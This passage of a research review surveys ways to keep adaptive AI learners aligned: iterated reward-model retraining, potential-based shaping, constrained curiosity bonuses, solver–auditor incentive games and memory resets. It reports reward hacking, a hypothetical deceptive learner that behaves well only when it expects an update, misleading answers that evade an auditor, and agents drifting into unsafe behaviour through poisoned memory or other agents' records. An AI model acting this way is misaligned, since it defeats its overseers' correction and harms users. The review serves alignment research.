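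Leike cautions that a system may change its own inputs faster than developers update the reward model, a network that learns from human feedback to predict how people would rate an answer. The system would then learn to satisfy an outdated reward model.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well repeated updates keep a reward model accurate. In each of four rounds, a language model with 410 million parameters gave pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a much larger model, standing in for human judges, picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a small reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it.

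In the first round, models that moved far from their starting point ended with negative scores from the judge. In later rounds, the reward model's scores matched the judge's much more closely, especially when the reward model was trained on comparisons from all rounds rather than only the latest. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained after the fourth.

The most reliable method returned the language model to its original weights before each round. When training continued from the latest weights, the judge's average score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the model's answers becoming less varied. The loss of variety resembles the bandit player's hardened habit of hardly ever trying the other arm. Resetting the weights avoids this problem, but it discards what the model learned in earlier rounds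 and limits how far it can improve.

Developers can also reweight old comparisons to suit the current model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that ordinary training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because the reward model learned from answers by an earlier version of the language model. It proposes giving old examples more weight if the current model is more likely than the earlier one to produce them. In simplified form, if a kind of answer has grown from 1% to 20% of the model's output, examples of it count 20 times as much. Reweighting can't help with answers the earlier version never gave.

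These studies tested whether a reward can keep up with a changing system. No published study seems to have tested Leike's whole proposal on an inner learner that adapts by itself between updates. Retraining also only corrects behaviour that loses reward, so it would have little effect on a deceptive learner that behaves well whenever it expects an update.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Some inner rewards, such as the novelty bonus for the worm-eating agent, help a weak learner but may distract a stronger one. Andrew Ng and colleagues found a form of bonus in 1999 that can't change which behaviour is best. In this method, called potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which indicates how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

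F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose that states A, B and C have potentials of 0, 2 and 5, and that γ = 0.9. An agent that goes around the loop once receives these bonuses:

| Move | Bonus | Discounted to the start of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.25 |
| C to A | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4.05 |
| Total | | 0 |

If the designer rewarded the first two moves but did not penalize the third, each lap would be worth 4.05, and the agent could gain reward by going in circles. With the penalty included, the bonuses over an endless run add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't influence this total, so the behaviour that earns the most reward with the bonuses also earns the most without them.

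Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extended this result to agents that learn. Their potential φ depends on the agent's whole history h, so a bonus can reward the agent for gathering information as well as for reaching a place:

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

In their version of meta-reinforcement learning, only the outer learner receives the bonuses, while the inner learner sees the real payouts. They proved that the inner learning algorithm that is best with the bonuses is also best without them, and that no other form of bonus guarantees this for every problem.

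They tested the result on the bandit whose arms give a reward with probability 0.9 and 0.1, with ten pulls per lifetime. Early in training, the network tried the second arm too often, so they set the potential to the number of times the network had pulled the first arm that gave a reward. The network learned faster and still reached the best strategy. When they gave that number directly as a bonus instead, the network learned to stay with the first arm that gave a reward, even if later pulls went badly. A player who switches after every 0 gets its first reward from the worse arm in about 6% of lifetimes, and staying there yields an average of 0.1 per pull instead of 0.9.

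The theorem removes one cause of misalignment, bonuses that favour the wrong learning algorithm. It gives no reason to expect a player who follows payouts rather than one who follows flashes of light, because both do equally well in training with or without the bonuses. It also describes the best algorithm, which training may not find.

Lidayan and colleagues also have a result for an ordinary agent that receives the bonuses itself. If the potential can only rise during training and has an upper limit, then eventually a policy that is best with the bonuses is also best without them, to within an arbitrarily small margin. In one test, only one of 100 levers gave a reward, and the potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. The agent explored more than it did without a bonus and then settled on the right lever. An agent with a bonus for varied choices kept leaving the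 right lever to collect that bonus.

In another test, a car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Rewarding the agent directly for its distance from the bottom taught it to avoid the goal, because reaching the goal ended the episode and stopped the bonuses. A potential based on the greatest distance so far helped the agent reach the goal sooner.

Shaping is often safe partly because it changes little. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) shows that the state-based version leaves the average update of a basic policy-gradient algorithm unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. This kind of shaping also would not have helped the forgetful worm-eating agent, which needed a bonus that changed its plan.

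Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, measured this drawback in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare. None of the earlier methods they tried for making curiosity bonuses safe did better than the plain curiosity bonus. Their own method, which adjusts the bonus only where it would change which actions are best for the game score, did better. But it has to estimate the future score and the future bonus, so in practice its guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

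An earlier method put the requirement into the objective instead of the bonus. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, look for the policy π that solves

maximise J_task+bonus(π), subject to J_task(π) = the highest possible J_task.

The highest possible task reward is unknown, so the algorithm trains a second policy on task reward alone for comparison. If the policy trained with the bonus earns less task reward than the second, the algorithm raises a number α and multiplies the task reward by 1 + α.

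The strong learner with a novelty bonus gathered 80 units of food instead of 100, and the second policy provides the comparison that was missing for it. Suppose the learner earns 30 novelty points when it gathers 80 units and none when it gathers 100. With α = 0, it prefers gathering 80 units, for a total of 110 points, to gathering 100 units for 100 points. Once α exceeds 0.5, it prefers gathering 100 units.

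Across 61 Atari games, the method had a 65% chance of beating an agent trained on game score alone, compared with 49% for an agent with a standard curiosity bonus. The gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues used another kind of curiosity bonus, and the method doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

### Incentives that change during training

An outer loop can also revise the inner rewards as the learner improves. Gupta and colleagues let an outer learner set the weights of the main reward and a designer's extra reward according to how well the resulting agent did on the main reward. If the extra reward was harmful, the outer learner could reduce its weight to zero.

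*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. One model, the solver, writes a program or declines to answer. Another, the auditor, reads the program and either accepts it or writes a test meant to expose a mistake. Training rewards both, and a slower controller sets the size of each reward and penalty.

A formula in the paper shows why a fixed penalty may disappoint. Suppose that the solver gains Ω from a misleading answer, and that an audit makes an honest answer worth D more than a misleading one. The auditor earns c for catching a misleading answer, pays k for each audit and loses f for a false alarm. Neither model gains by changing its behaviour when

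share of honest answers = (c − k)/(c + f), share of answers audited = Ω/D.

With c = 1, k = 0.2, f = 0.6, Ω = 0.5 and D = 2, half the answers are honest and the auditor checks a quarter of all answers. If a heavier penalty doubles D, the auditor checks only one-eighth, but half the answers are still honest. This is because greater deterrence gives the auditor less reason to check, which cancels the penalty's effect on the solver. This balance is generally unstable, so the researchers argue for rewards that keep changing.

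In the experiment, the solver and the auditor were both versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters. The controller chose among eight sets of rewards. After each choice, the solver trained, then the auditor, and the controller scored the results on separate problems. It gave 1 point for a correct program that the auditor accepted, 0.5 for a mistake that the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a mistake that nobody caught. It used these scores to choose the next set of rewards, giving less weight to older scores because the models had changed since then.

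Over 80 rounds, wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all the solver's responses, counting those in which it declined to answer. The share ended at about 60% with fixed rewards and at 62.2% when the solver was trained alone. The system also did better when the controller changed the rewards less often and the models trained longer between changes. This is consistent with the argument for a slow outer learner that waits until the inner one has adapted.

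On 400 problems from another benchmark, the solver gave wrong programs in 56.8% of cases, compared with 84% for one system with fixed rewards. But it declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems, and its total score on the controller's own measure was also lower. The balance between answering and declining did not suit the new problems. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the controller should keep adapting on the new problems, which again requires a reward that developers can trust on those problems.

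Each method had only one training run, and programs are far easier to test than most other work. The result is promising evidence that changing incentives can help, but not that doing so would keep a more capable learner aligned. Adding an outer loop can also undo limits that designers want to keep. Krueger's group tried context swapping as a remedy, but it failed in their news simulation.

### Resetting and reviewing memory

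Erasing a frozen model's memory undoes any drift that the memory caused, but it also removes useful experience and does not fix any fault in the weights.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, compared language models with and without a memory that mixed correct notes with misleading ones. Each model dealt with three related requests in a row, and the program added its answers to the memory. Some tasks asked for advice, while others were workflows with tools such as email. The share of unsafe responses to the third request was:

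| Task | Model | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 21.2% |
| Advice | Qwen3-Next-80B | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| Advice | Qwen3-32B | 89.8% | 66.7% |
| Workflow | Qwen3-Next-80B | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| Workflow | Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Removing the memory made the models safer when they gave advice, but in workflows they were just as unsafe without it, so a reset would not have helped there. Xie and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from the memory rather than from the model's lack of knowledge, but the workflow results don't support this.

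Developers could keep the memory and have the model correct it. In the advice tasks, a tool for rewriting misleading notes, together with web search, reduced Gemini's unsafe answers to the third request from 55% to 14%. When simulated users praised risky answers and criticised careful ones, the tools reduced unsafe answers from 80% to 30%. The benefit was smaller in workflows, and with a more elaborate memory system the correction tool raised Qwen3-32B's unsafe responses from 72.3% to 84.3%. Most models also became worse at spotting misleading notes from one request to the next.

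A true note in an agent's memory can still cause harm when it is applied to the wrong task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored personal preferences, such as impatience or a wish to save money, in the agents' memory and then gave the agents professional tasks to which these preferences didn't apply. The preferences affected tool use in all eight models. Prompt warnings and relevance filters only partly fixed the problem.

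More recent methods check each note before an agent relies on it. *GLOVE* (2026) compares stored notes with current feedback from the environment, which should catch outdated advice. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests a note in imagined situations, including some where it should help, some where it should make no difference and some where using it would be risky. A reviewer could use such tests to remove a note about generous refunds while keeping one about a customer's address.

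A reset has to cover what an agent receives from other agents as well as its own notes. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models in a stock-trading simulation kept to their assigned goal under pressure, but often abandoned it after reading the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

### Limits on what adapts, and when

Developers can restrict which parts of a system can change. For example, they can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. Removing the adapter restores the old model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a method that reduces the loss of safety from training an adapter, but adds that developers also need to record where each adapter came from and when it is active, and be able to undo it. The survey also warns that evidence of improved ability is not evidence of safety.

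Limits on actions help too. If an agent can refund at most $50 without approval and someone reviews its work after every 100 decisions, undeserved refunds can cost at most $5,000 before the review. This brings the task closer to the low-stakes condition but delays larger refunds.

Reviews also have to be frequent enough. If the gap just before an update is vN/α, as in the earlier model, keeping it below g requires an update at least every αg/v episodes. With v = 0.01, α = 0.5 and g = 0.1, that means every five episodes. Developers would have to measure v before they could set this schedule.

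*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the distance in meaning between an agent's memory and a trusted record. But one sentence about refunds in the memory may barely change that distance while changing many of the agent's decisions. A more direct method is to repeat a fixed set of safety tests, as *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) did before and after agents gathered experience.

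There is little evidence about how fast agents drift in practice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports simulations by Lam and colleagues in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, and treats this figure as only an order of magnitude. Lam's group modelled drift as a random process like diffusion. In the simplest such process, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, so resetting four times as often only halves that distance. Drift can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues found that one agent's safety stayed stable and then collapsed at round 60, so a reset schedule based on its average drift up to then would have given no warning.

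No published experiment appears to have compared different reset schedules, or to have timed updates by an agent's measured drift. The evidence for each condition is therefore uneven:

| Condition for coupling | Measure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reward remains accurate in new situations | Retraining with an updated reward | Moderate for small language models with a simulated judge; no test of the full proposal on an inner learner |
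| Developers notice when tasks change | Monitoring and repeated tests | Weak; rare changes are easy to miss |
| Mistakes do little harm before correction | Safe exploration and limits on actions | Good in principle for small, reversible mistakes; little direct testing |
| Bonuses don't change the best behaviour | Potential-based shaping | Strong, with proofs and small experiments; limited help on hard tasks |
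| Inner rewards suit the learner's current ability | Constrained bonuses and adaptive incentives | Moderate in Atari games; preliminary in language models, with one run per method |
| Memory doesn't pull behaviour off course | Resets, review and correction of notes | Mixed; clear benefits for advice, little or none in some workflows |
| Correction keeps up with drift | Updates timed to the rate of drift | Simple models only; no direct test |
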